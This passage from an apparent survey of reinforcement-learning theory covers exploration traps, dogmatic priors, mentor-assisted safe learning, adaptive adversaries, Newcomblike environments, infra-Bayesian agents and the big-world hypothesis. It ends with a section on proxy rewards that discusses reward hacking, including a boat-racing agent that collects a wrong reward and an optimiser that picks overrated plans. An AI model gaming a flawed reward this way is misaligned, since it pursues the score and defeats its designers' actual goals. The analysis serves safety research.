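A year later, the same researchers studied such agents in dangerous environments in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020). They call an event accessible infinitely often if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following a computable plan of fixed length would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. They prove that, for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, each event, with probability 1, either happens or stops being accessible.

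If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either gets destroyed or permanently loses any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. The paper calls the second outcome incapacitation. It wouldn't limit a chess program, but a person or robot that can't come to harm whatever it does must have very little freedom to act.

The proof relies on another hidden reward. Suppose the agent tries a plan only seven times, even though the situation it applies to keeps recurring. Some computable environment matches the real one until the eighth try, then gives the maximum reward for ever. The agent never makes that try, so it can't tell the two environments apart. In the second one it would miss the reward for ever, which contradicts its guarantee. The agent must therefore try every computable plan infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If each try of a dangerous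 plan has a 1% chance of being fatal, the chance of surviving 500 tries is below 0.7%, and the chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

The theorem assumes that no course of action in the real environment keeps the agent's reward close to the maximum forever, because an agent already getting such reward would have no reason to explore further. A similar result holds for the weak standard if the dangerous situation takes up a lasting share of the agent's time.

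The theorem is better read as a reason not to want strong asymptotic optimality. It doesn't predict that any particular robot will destroy itself, because no computable agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. Cohen and colleagues say their results apply to any agent that can't rule out a computable environment in advance, but they prove less than that. Hutter's AIXI is a counterexample that they discuss themselves. This idealised agent predicts the results of its actions with a mixture like Solomonoff's and chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. It rules out no computable environment, yet it may stop exploring.

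In a simplified example, one action always gives 1/2. Another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially believes there is a 50% chance that this step will never come. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if a try at step 100 fails, the agent is 99% sure that the action will always give 0, and the expected value of another try is at most 0.46. The agent therefore never tries it again, even if the action would have started giving 1 at step 200. It isn't asymptotically optimal, but it acts sensibly given its beliefs.

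### A prior that makes an agent obey

How much a Bayesian agent explores depends on its prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that a bad prior can dictate the agent's behaviour almost completely. The construction starts with any computable policy, such as "do nothing". It then adds an environment that behaves as the agent's original mixture predicts while the agent follows this policy, but gives reward 0 forever after the first departure from it. The new prior, which Leike and Hutter call the dogmatic prior, gives weight 1/2 to this environment and ε/2 to the original mixture, so it still gives some weight to every environment that the original did.

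With ε at 0.01, the agent is about 99% certain that departing from the policy leads to hell. Departing has an expected value of at most 0.0099, because it can earn reward only if the threat is false, which the agent gives about a 1% chance. The agent therefore obeys as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Obeying never produces evidence against the threat, because both parts of the prior make the same predictions while the agent follows the policy, so the agent may obey for its whole life even if the threat is false.

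In prediction, bad initial weights add only a limited amount of error to Solomonoff's mixture. Here, the agent avoids the observation that would correct them. Leike and Hutter show that, for any computable policy, a suitable prior brings AIXI's value arbitrarily close to that policy's value in any environment. The prior is contrived, and they present it as an unlucky or adversarial choice. But ruling it out requires an account of which priors are natural, and no one has one yet because simplicity depends on the programming language. Extra exploration would show the agent that the threatened punishment isn't real, but enough exploration to guarantee asymptotic optimality again risks destroying the agent.

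### Assuming that mistakes are recoverable

Most theoretical work avoids this dilemma by assuming that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Some papers consider only environments where the agent can reach any state from any other, and others reset the agent at the end of each episode. As Kosoy puts it, most known methods with guarantees either assume no mistake is fatal or accept many fatal mistakes during training. That is reasonable for a board game or a simulator, where a destroyed agent can start again.

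Cohen and colleagues argue that assuming mistakes are recoverable is worse than an ordinary simplification. An algorithm built for noise that follows a bell curve usually does only slightly worse on real noise, but one built for recoverable mistakes ignores catastrophic failure, which is the main concern when mistakes can't be undone. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, add that training in a laboratory can't solve the problem, because a sufficiently general agent will meet new situations once people use it. They also group asymptotic optimality with the assumption of recoverable mistakes, since it doesn't count what the agent has already lost.

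### Pessimism

An agent could instead assume the worst. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a Bayesian agent that keeps only its most probable models of the world, adding them in order until their total probability reaches β. It then chooses the policy whose worst result among these models is best. If it keeps both worlds in the two-door problem, each door has a worst case of 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. It then lets a mentor decide. It may also defer when the mentor seems likely to do much better.

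The safety proof relies on a threat like the one in the dogmatic prior, but here the threat is useful. For any event that has not yet happened, the threat is a model that matches the real environment until the event happens and gives reward 0 forever afterwards. While the agent keeps this model, the worst-case value of causing the event is 0, so the agent will do something else or defer. The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the prior weight of the threatening model. The designers need not describe the event, or even think of it, as long as it is simple enough for the agent's models to detect.

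If w is one in a million, this bound guarantees safety with 99% probability only when β is at least 0.99999999. A period under the mentor's control can improve the starting weights. The argument also applies to beneficial unprecedented events. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as its mentor and almost never asks for help, but they give no tractable algorithm for the general case.

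### Asking a mentor

The 2020 paper on curiosity proposes a similar division of labour, with an agent called Mentee that leaves all exploration to a mentor. Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it asks the mentor to act tends to zero. Cohen and colleagues argue that the mentor should choose actions rather than veto the agent's, because people may fail to recognise a complicated series of actions as dangerous even though they would never carry it out themselves.

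*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how often an agent has to ask a mentor for help. In each of T rounds, the agent receives an input and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. The payoff of an action is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds. The agent never observes the payoffs, but it can reuse the mentor's advice. Taking the action that the mentor chose for a similar input lowers the payoff by at most L times the distance between the inputs.

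The negative theorem covers any agent that asks the mentor for advice in a vanishing share of rounds. In the worst case, the agent's probability of causing a catastrophe tends to 1, even though the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the inputs, which are numbers between 0 and 1, into equal sections and picks one safe action for each section independently, so advice about one section gives no information about the next. The other action is harmless at the section's edges and riskiest in the middle.

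Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with L equal to 1. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections and can only guess there. It takes the wrong action about 450,000 times, with an average risk of catastrophe of one in 40,000 each time, so its probability of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000. The proof needs more sections than questions but fewer than rounds. With a section for every round, each mistake would carry so little risk that the agent would have a fair chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

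This mentor's policy has no pattern from one section to the next. The positive theorem excludes such mentors by assuming that the policy belongs to a known class with finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every combination of answers, and it is 1 for rules of the form "brake if the reading is above some threshold". The inputs must also not be too concentrated, unless the class satisfies a stricter condition. The algorithm weighs the candidate policies by how well they have matched the mentor's advice and picks one to propose an action. It asks the mentor if the input is far from every input for which it has recorded the mentor choosing that action. The weighting makes mistakes rare, and checking the distance limits the harm from those that remain. As T grows, the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe and the share of rounds in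 which it asks both tend to zero.

An agent that avoids catastrophe may still achieve nothing else. The 2024 paper left open whether the method could also secure high reward when actions change the state permanently. The 2025 paper proves that it can, even in Markov decision processes with infinitely many states and no resets. The agent and the mentor start in the same state, and each one's later states depend on its own actions. If the mentor opens the good door and the agent opens the bad one, regret grows by 1 at every step.

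The proof splits this regret into two parts: the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor would have reached, and the loss from acting worse than the mentor would in the states actually reached. It treats a departure from the mentor's likely path as a catastrophe that can lose all T steps of reward. The total probability of such a departure tends to zero, so the expected loss grows more slowly than T.

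The agent may still need a great deal of help. If n numbers describe each state, the bound on the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)) after T rounds. Leaving out constant factors, the bound after a million rounds is 3% when n is 1, 53% when n is 10 and 93% when n is 100. When n is 10, halving the bound takes about four million times as many rounds. Plaut and colleagues don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use. It has to measure the distance between situations perfectly, which they compare to the unsolved problem of detecting unfamiliar inputs. Their definition of regret also compares the agent with the mentor, so the agent has no regret if the mentor leads it through the wrong door.

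### Doing better than the mentor

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning aims for the best possible reward, even with a mediocre mentor. The agent has a finite number of hypotheses, each describing a Markov decision process with finitely many states. The mentor must avoid actions with grave irreversible consequences and have some chance of taking the best action in each state. In Cohen and colleagues' summary, the agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take it there. It can then learn which of these safe actions is best, and its average regret tends to zero as the discount factor approaches 1. This depends on the agent returning to the same states.

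The guarantee fails in arbitrary environments because many small losses can add up to a trap. Suppose an agent chooses between actions a and b for 1,000 steps and then takes a third action, "commit". Over the next 1,000 steps, it receives rewards of 1 with a frequency equal to the share of a among its earlier choices in world A, or the share of b in world B. No other step gives any reward. Always choosing a earns 1,000 in world A and nothing in world B. The two shares can't add up to more than 1, so every policy earns at most 500 on average in at least one world.

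A mentor who tosses a coin between a and b, and commits at the right time, seems to meet both of Kosoy's conditions. Each wrong choice loses only about one step's reward, and the mentor makes the right choice half the time. But this mentor behaves identically in both worlds, and the environment gives no feedback before the commitment, so the agent can't learn which world it is in until its choices no longer matter. It can match the mentor's average of 500 by tossing a coin too, but no policy can guarantee more. A stronger condition could also require the mentor to avoid small losses far in the future, but such a mentor would already have to know most of what the agent is trying to learn.

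## Proofs about environments that react to the learner or outgrow it

A trap harms a learner through a single action. Other environments respond to the learner's behavior every round, as a rival player or a market would, and a learner can do badly in them without taking any one fatal action. The performance a learner can guarantee depends on what the environment can respond to, and the easiest case is an environment that doesn't respond at all.

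### Losses fixed in advance

Suppose someone who knows the learner's algorithm chooses every action's loss for every round before the first round. (Losses in this area usually range from 0 to 1, so a loss of 1 is a missed reward of 1.) The diagonal construction defeats any deterministic learner in this setting. With two actions, this person assigns a loss of 1 to the action the algorithm will take and 0 to the other, so the learner loses 1 in every round. Over T rounds, the losses of the two actions add up to T, so one action has a total loss of at most T/2, and the learner's regret against always playing that action is at least T/2.

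A learner that randomises can avoid this. The standard example is Exp3, a bandit algorithm that Peter Auer and colleagues published in 2002. In a common version, every action starts with the same weight, and each round has four steps:

1. Choose an action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
2. Observe the loss of that action only.
3. Estimate the action's loss as the observed loss divided by the probability of having chosen it. Estimate every other action's loss as 0.
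4. Multiply each action's weight by e^(−η × estimated loss), where η is a small step size.

The division in step 3 makes up for the rounds in which Exp3 doesn't see an action's loss. If it plays an action with probability 0.2 and the loss is 0.5, the estimate is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 when the action is played and 0 otherwise, which averages to the actual loss of 0.5.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, give the regret bound as √(7Tk ln k) for T rounds and k actions. With two actions, the bound is about 99 after 1,000 rounds and 3,115 after a million, which is 0.3% of the million rounds. As with randomised predictors, the guarantee holds only if nobody knows the draws in advance.

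The bound only compares Exp3 with playing the same action every round. If the good action alternates between A and B, each fixed action loses half the time, so Exp3 can also lose half the time and have no regret. The bound is therefore consistent with the earlier proof that every computable randomised predictor errs about half the time on some sequence that another program predicts perfectly.

### When the environment reacts

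An adaptive adversary is an environment that chooses its responses in light of the learner's past actions. The usual definition of regret gives strange results here. Write fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) for the loss in round t, which may now depend on every action so far. If the learner plays x₁, x₂ and so on, its standard regret against a fixed action y is

Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y).

The second sum is the loss from playing y in each round t while the environment still responds to the learner's actual past moves. No learner could achieve that total, because if it had played y in every round, the environment would have responded to y. Arora and colleagues therefore define policy regret, which replaces the second sum with Σ fₜ(y, …, y), the loss the learner would have had if it had played y from the start.

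Standard regret can be 0 even when policy regret is near its maximum. Suppose an environment tosses a coin before the first round to decide which of two actions to punish. No action causes a loss in the first round. If the learner's first action is the punished one, it loses 1 in each of the next 999 rounds, whatever it does. Otherwise it never loses anything. Standard regret is 0 in both cases, because within any round both actions give the same loss. But the learner has a 50% chance of starting with the punished action, and always playing the other would have avoided all loss, so its expected policy regret is 499.5. This holds for every learner, including Exp3. With 100 actions, of which the environment punishes all but one, expected policy regret rises to about 989.

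Arora and colleagues use this kind of environment, without the coin, to prove that no bandit algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than time against every adaptive adversary. They choose an action that the given learner has a positive probability of playing first and punish it, which makes that action a trap like the wrong door in the previous section.

In their second example, which contains no trap, the adversary runs a copy of Exp3 on the learner's history and sets the loss of each action equal to the probability that Exp3 will play it. An action's loss therefore rises with its probability, so Exp3 drifts back towards equal probabilities and, with two actions, loses at least 0.5 per round on average. If a learner always plays A instead, the adversary's copy records losses only for A and lowers its probability, which lowers its loss. With a step size of 0.02, always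 playing A loses about 35 in total over 1,000 rounds, while Exp3 loses at least 500. Exp3 could reduce its losses at any time by switching to A, but nothing in its rule leads it to try the same action for long enough. Adversaries trained against Go programs exploit fixed habits in a similar way.

A learner can keep its standard regret low by making every action perform badly. Arora and colleagues write that such an algorithm "is merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". Suppose that after a certain action, the environment always gives every action a loss of 1 in the next round. A learner that plays this action forever has almost no standard regret, because from the second round on, every alternative has the same loss.

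### Adversaries with short memories

The negative result needs an environment that can penalize the learner indefinitely for its first action. If the environment responds only to the current action and the m before it, Arora and colleagues can adapt any algorithm with low standard regret to handle it. Their method divides the rounds into batches. The learner plays one action throughout each batch, then passes the average loss to Exp3, which treats the batch as one round. After the first m rounds of a batch, the environment is responding only to that batch's action, so the losses are the same as if the learner had played it all along.

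Longer batches waste a smaller share of the rounds on old reactions, but they also give Exp3 fewer chances to learn. The best compromise is a batch length proportional to the cube root of T. This gives a policy regret of at most about

(m + 1) × (7k ln k)^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

With two actions and a memory of one round, the bound after a million rounds is about 42,700, or 4.3% of the rounds, using batches of 47 rounds. After 1,000 rounds it is 43%, which is a weak guarantee. A memory of one round covers some practical cases, such as a trader who pays a fee for each change of position. The learner doesn't have to know the memory length m. Limiting the environment's memory serves the same purpose as assuming that mistakes are recoverable, because an action has no effect more than m rounds later.

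Even this mild form of reaction makes learning harder. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) report in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that Ofer Dekel and others later proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can improve on regret of order T^(2/3). If the losses are fixed in advance, regret of order √T is possible.

The 2018 paper also shows that a learner sometimes has to choose between the two kinds of regret. In its example, if the last two actions were the same, repeating that action earns 0.5 and switching earns 1. If they differed, any action earns 0. Always playing A earns about 500 in 1,000 rounds, which is the best possible, but its standard regret is also about 500 because B would have earned 1 in each round. Alternating between A and B earns nothing but has a lower standard regret, 0, because no action would have earned anything in any round.

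This conflict disappears if the environment is another player and both players use stable learning algorithms with low standard regret. An algorithm is stable if changing the other player's last few actions only slightly changes the probabilities of its own actions, as is the case for Exp3. Both players then also have low policy regret, because small changes in behaviour provoke only small reactions, and ignoring those reactions does little harm.

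### Games with several steps

In a Markov game, two players act at the same time in each state, and their actions together determine the rewards and the next state. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) studies learners that play K episodes of such a game, each H steps long. It compares the learner with the best single policy for the opponents the learner met. This comparison accounts for how an opponent would have reacted to that policy within each episode, but not how it might have changed its strategy between episodes.

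One lower bound uses a game with a single state. At each of H steps, both players choose 0 or 1, and the learner earns a reward of 1 only if the two choices match at the final step. The opponent draws its H digits at random before each episode, so every learner wins half the episodes on average. A policy chosen in hindsight can do better by matching the opponent's first H − 1 digits to those in the episodes already played and choosing the digit that followed. With 21 steps, there are about a million possible openings, so nearly all the openings in 1,000 episodes will be different. This policy therefore wins nearly every time, and the learner's regret is about 500. Over K episodes, the regret is at least of the order of K or 2^H, whichever is smaller, even if the opponent reveals its full strategy after each episode.

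The theorem is correct, but it shows less about learners than the word "exponential" suggests. The opponent isn't hostile and doesn't react to anything. The learner falls short only of a policy whose actions were set in advance and happen to match the coin tosses, and no learner could have earned the missing reward. The result rules out a certain kind of guarantee because the comparison class is large enough to contain a policy that fits any noise perfectly.

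A second, more troubling bound from the same paper covers a learner that sees only the opponent's actions and is compared only with policies that choose an action from the current state and step. The proof uses the opponent's memory as a hidden state. Suppose the opponent works like a combination lock with a fixed secret code of 20 binary digits. It watches the learner's 20 moves and lets the learner win only if every move matches the code. A simple policy that enters the code wins every episode. A learner that doesn't know the code rules out one possibility with each failure, so after 1,000 episodes its chance of having found the code is about one in a thousand. The learner misses nearly all the attainable reward even though the opponent never changes its strategy.

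If the opponent reveals its strategy after each episode, the learner can open this lock after seeing the strategy once. Liu and colleagues prove that in this setting, whatever strategy the opponent uses, a variant of Exp3 that weights whole policies instead of actions has regret of order √K against all policies that depend only on state and step. However, the number of such policies is enormous. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can keep regret growing more slowly than K in general unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently, which few computer scientists expect.

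### Other learners as the environment

Many applications treat other agents as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that this treatment is exact if the other agents keep their policies fixed and fails if they are also learning. Each learner then faces an environment that changes because of its own behaviour.

A group of learners may never settle at a Nash equilibrium, the natural resting point, where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In matching pennies, where the copier wants the coins to match and the evader wants them to differ, the only equilibrium is for both to toss fair coins. Suppose instead that the copier repeats the evader's last move, and the evader plays the opposite of the copier's last move. With the copier's move listed first, play starting from two zeros runs (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (1,0) and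 then repeats. Each player chooses 0 half the time and wins half the time, as in equilibrium, but a player who noticed the pattern could win every round.

More sophisticated rules can also fail. A learning rule is uncoupled if a player adjusts their strategy without using the other players' payoffs, which they usually don't know. Garrido-Merchán's survey includes results showing that, under fairly general conditions, no uncoupled rule leads the players to a Nash equilibrium in every game. Learners with low standard regret do reach a weaker kind of equilibrium on average, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others carried on as before.

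In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in a repeated game learn to predict one another, and end up close to a Nash equilibrium, if each starts with some positive probability on the strategies the others are using. They called this condition a grain of truth. It is hard to satisfy because each player's best strategy depends on its beliefs about the others, whose best strategies depend on their beliefs about it. Players need a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. The class of computable strategies doesn't meet this requirement, because the best response to a mixture of all of them is not computable.

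*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) solves the problem with a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether some program, possibly itself, will give a certain output with probability above p. The oracle must answer correctly if the probability is above or below p, but may answer at random if it is exactly p. This exception defeats the diagonal construction. For example, a program could query whether it is more likely to output 0 than 1, then do the opposite of what the oracle indicates. Either fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 0 with probability exactly one half, so the random answer is allowed.

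Programs with access to such an oracle can compute a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class itself. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players with these beliefs eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the immediate reward end up choosing each side about half the time.

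Earlier theorems had suggested that this was impossible. John Nachbar proved that in many repeated games no class of strategies can satisfy four conditions together: players learn to predict each other, simple changes to a strategy, such as renaming the actions, give another strategy in the class, every player has a nearly best response in the class, and every randomised strategy has a deterministic counterpart that only takes actions the randomised one might take with reasonable probability. The new class violates the fourth condition because it contains a strategy that, at step t, queries the oracle for program number t's action and does the opposite, so every deterministic program acts differently from it at some step.

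Dean Foster and Peyton Young argue differently. They add a small random number to each payoff, so two actions almost never have exactly equal value. A rational player then has no reason to randomise, and its opponent can exploit it. Wyeth and colleagues reply that such arbitrary real numbers fall outside their class of computable games, and that the oracle can influence beliefs enough to make two values exactly equal.

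They extend the result to unknown games by using Thompson sampling, in which a player draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. The probability that each player is close to its best response tends to 1. Like other asymptotic guarantees, this one does not account for past losses or traps. The players also need a shared oracle. A program can approximate one so that its answers are eventually right, but it cannot detect when this has happened. Wyeth and colleagues admit that the assumption of a shared oracle is hard to justify. The theorem therefore proves that mutual prediction is logically possible but gives little reason to expect it among separately built learners.

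### Environments that respond to the policy

Some environments respond to what a learner is disposed to do, before it does anything. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues) describes a self-driving car that a company tests by choosing at random each morning between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know the day's style, so they treat the car the same either way, and careful driving scores better. If the company then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of these cars. The test correctly measured the value of driving carefully on a given day, but not the value of always driving carefully.

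Bell and colleagues model this with Newcomblike decision processes, in which rewards and transitions may depend on the agent's action probabilities as well as its actions. The name comes from Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In their version, an agent can take an opaque box or take both that box and a transparent one containing 5. The agent takes only the opaque box with probability p, and a predictor who knows the agent's policy has put 10 in that box with the same probability. Taking only the opaque box yields 10p on average and taking both yields 10p + 5, so taking both looks better by 5 under any policy. Yet an agent that always takes both boxes earns 5, while one that always takes only the opaque box earns 10.

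Many reinforcement learners estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner explores enough and settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is among the best available given that the learner has that policy. In Newcomb's problem the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so the learner gets half the attainable reward. The learner compares actions as standard regret does, holding the environment's response fixed.

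In another example, no deterministic policy is stable. Death will visit either Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and a traveller who is in the other city earns 10. Death can predict the traveller's policy, but not the outcome of a random draw, and chooses each city with the same probability as the traveller. A traveller who always chooses the same city earns 0 and would do better in the other. Tossing a fair coin earns 5 on average and is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one. A learner that takes the action with the highest estimated reward, apart from increasingly rare random tries, never chooses the two cities with equal probability, so it can't settle on any policy.

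Learners whose choices change more gradually can do better. In a variant where a traveller who meets Death in Aleppo still gets a reward of 5, the best policy is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. Bell and colleagues simulated learners whose choices start out nearly random and become more decisive over time, and found that they reliably reached this policy if the change was slow enough. Every problem in which rewards vary continuously with the policy has a ratifiable policy, but learners don't always find it. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem that pushes such learners away from its only ratifiable policy. They also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same action probabilities as the learner, with a reward of −10 for a loss and 1 for a win, and the learners kept changing their favourite action. They suspect that this never stops but haven't proved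 it.

*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, by Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), considers environments that simulate the agent to determine what it would do in hypothetical situations. The paper argues that an agent must take account of its own behaviour to do well across many such environments.

### Planning for the worst model

An agent could avoid the mistake in Newcomb's problem by comparing whole policies, as agents do in infra-Bayesianism, a framework that Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed for agents whose hypotheses don't include the true environment. An infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities where it has grounds for them and otherwise keeps a set of models without averaging over them. Like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, it then chooses the policy with the best worst case. When an observation rules out some possibilities,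 the agent still counts the reward it would have received in them as a constant, so that its later choices agree with the plan it would have made at the start.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working version, for problems with a single state. They tested it on a Newcomb problem with 10 in the opaque box, 1 in the transparent box and a predictor of accuracy α. Always taking only the opaque box earns 10α on average and always taking both earns 1 + 10(1 − α), so the first policy is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly on both sides of this threshold. But the researchers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn, and the worst case did not affect its choices. Any planner that compared policies using the same information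 would have made the same choices.

In the more informative test, the agent had to learn which of two actions gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and which with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, but not in safe ones, the better-looking action also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world and prepared for the worse of the two possibilities. The Bayesian agents in the table started with a definite probability for this and always took the action with the highest expected reward.

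| Agent | Share of worlds that were risky | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| Bayesian, expecting 99% risky | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| Bayesian, expecting 1% risky | 99% | 65% | 609.6 |
| Infra-Bayesian | 1% | 0% | 39.6 |
| Bayesian, expecting 1% risky | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent was much safer than a Bayesian agent with badly wrong expectations, but no safer than one with correct expectations. In safe worlds, its caution led to a regret of 39.6, equivalent to playing the worse action for 99 rounds and losing 0.4 each round. The method protects against a wrong prior, and whether that protection is worth the lost reward depends on how likely the error is and how much harm it would do. The designers also had to know that risky worlds were possible, since the agent can only prepare for models in its set.

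In a further test, an unknown and possibly hostile mechanism chose new reward probabilities each round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first action and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always played the second action, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4, and would have done so however well the first one performed. Aryal and colleagues consider this the correct response. Over a long run, Exp3 would arguably be better. Its regret bound keeps its average reward over 10,000 rounds at most 0.031 below that of the second action, even against an adaptive adversary, and it can earn more reward if the first action keeps doing better. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage is that its guarantee holds from the first round.

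### Worlds too big for the learner

A learner can also do badly in an environment that does not react to it, because there is more to know than it can store. Suppose a building has 1,000 numbered rooms, each with two buttons, one of which always gives a reward of 1 and the other 0. An agent spends 100 steps in a room before moving to another at random, and can remember the right button for only ten rooms. If it memorises ten rooms and then stops learning, it is right about 50.5% of the time, because it has to guess in every other room. If it keeps overwriting its memory with the answer for the current room, it makes at most one mistake per visit and is right about 99.5% of the time.

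The big-world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton set out in 2024, is that real learners are generally in this position. The world is so much larger than any agent that the agent should keep adapting rather than expect to reach a final solution. This is a criticism of agents whose behaviour stops changing, not of fixed learners in general.

In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) define an agent's capacity as the amount of information its memory can hold about the past, and its error as the gap between its predictions and those based on the complete history. They divide this error into two parts, one from useful information the agent discards and one from useful information it fails to take in. An agent that stops learning takes in nothing, so it keeps making the second kind of error as long as new observations contain information about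 the future that its memory lacks.

They propose testing agents in environments where the lowest possible error shrinks only as a power of capacity. In the simplest case, ten times the capacity gives a tenth of the error. A single such environment is too hard for every agent with finite capacity, so there is no need to choose a different environment to defeat each agent. This is possible because the agents are compared with a predictor that remembers everything, which none of them can do.

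In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (December 2025), Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues tried to derive the limit on the agent's capacity from its place in the world. In their model the agent is a finite part of an environment that can carry out any computation. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent there would be a pattern on finitely many cells, and however large it is, there are sequences of behaviour it can't produce.

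They then propose a goal called interactivity, which is the Kolmogorov complexity of the agent's future behaviour minus the complexity that remains once its past behaviour is known. An agent that always repeats one action scores close to zero because its behaviour is simple, and an agent that acts by tossing coins scores close to zero because its past doesn't help to predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from the agent's past. Nobody can compute this quantity in general, so in practice they measure how much better a predictor does if it keeps learning than if it stays frozen. They prove that an agent pursuing this goal is limited by its capacity and that, if it stops learning, it does worse than it could.

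The second half of that theorem is nearly true by definition, because if the predictor stops learning, it becomes identical to the frozen one and the score is zero. The theorem doesn't show that an agent pursuing an ordinary reward, such as points in a game, has to keep learning.

The experiments test how well neural networks can keep producing behaviour that a continually learning predictor can follow and a frozen one can't. The agent observes only its own actions, so it has to generate this behaviour itself. Lewandowski and colleagues compared two kinds of deep network to choose the actions. Networks with the common ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, collapsed and produced actions with no predictable structure. Purely linear networks maintained their scores by producing a slowly changing wave, and did much better with more layers but only slightly better with wider ones.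 This is evidence that standard networks can lose the ability to adapt, but it is weak evidence about big worlds because the experiment contained no world outside the agent.

One could object that the limit lies in the learner, not the world. Nothing in the building with 1,000 rooms ever changes, and an agent that could remember 1,000 answers would eventually have nothing left to learn. Kumar and colleagues accept that whether an environment counts as changing depends on the agent, and their definition reflects this. They also point out that a small agent doesn't always benefit from continuing to learn. If every part of the past is equally informative about the future, the agent gains nothing by replacing an old memory with a new one, and the best small agent may settle on a fixed policy. They set such cases aside as unrealistic.

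The 2025 paper partly answers the objection, since an agent that is part of its world can never grow larger than that world. But being small matters only if the reward depends on more than the agent can store. A thermostat, for example, is a tiny part of its world, yet it can keep a room at 20 degrees with a fixed rule.

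## Proofs about learning from a wrong reward

The theorems so far assume that the reward is correct, so a learner fails only by missing reward that its environment offers. The boat-racing agent's reward was wrong, so the agent could collect plenty of it without doing what its designers wanted. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) illustrates this danger with a genie who grants King Midas's wish literally, so even his food and his daughter turn to gold.

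### How an optimiser resembles an adversary

A diagonal construction starts with a fixed learner, and an adversary then searches for an environment in which the learner errs. Training on a proxy reward has a similar structure, with the reward in place of the learner and the optimiser in place of the adversary. The designers fix the reward, and the optimiser then searches for behaviour that scores highly. If the proxy greatly overrates some behaviour, the search tends to settle on it.

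Suppose a robot can choose among 1,000 plans, and the proxy scores 990 of them correctly, all below 1. It gives the top score of 1 to five worthless plans and a score of 0 to five excellent ones. A robot that picks at random will choose an overrated plan once in 200 tries on average. One that picks the plan with the highest proxy score will choose an overrated plan every time, even though the proxy scores 99% of the plans correctly.

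Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, compare this to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on random lists but can be very slow on certain others. In their examples, such as the boat race, the agent prefers exactly the states with wrong rewards, which would be highly unlikely if the errors were scattered at random.

The analogy fails in other respects. An adversary would look for the plan with the lowest true reward, whereas an optimiser passes over any harmful plan that the proxy scores correctly. An error changes the optimiser's choice only if it raises a bad plan's score above those of all the good plans or lowers the best plan's score below another plan's. The optimiser also can't create new errors, so if the designers correct the five inflated scores, it picks the best of the correctly scored plans. In a diagonal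 construction, by contrast, each repair to the learner leads to another bad environment.

### A no-free-lunch theorem for corrupted rewards

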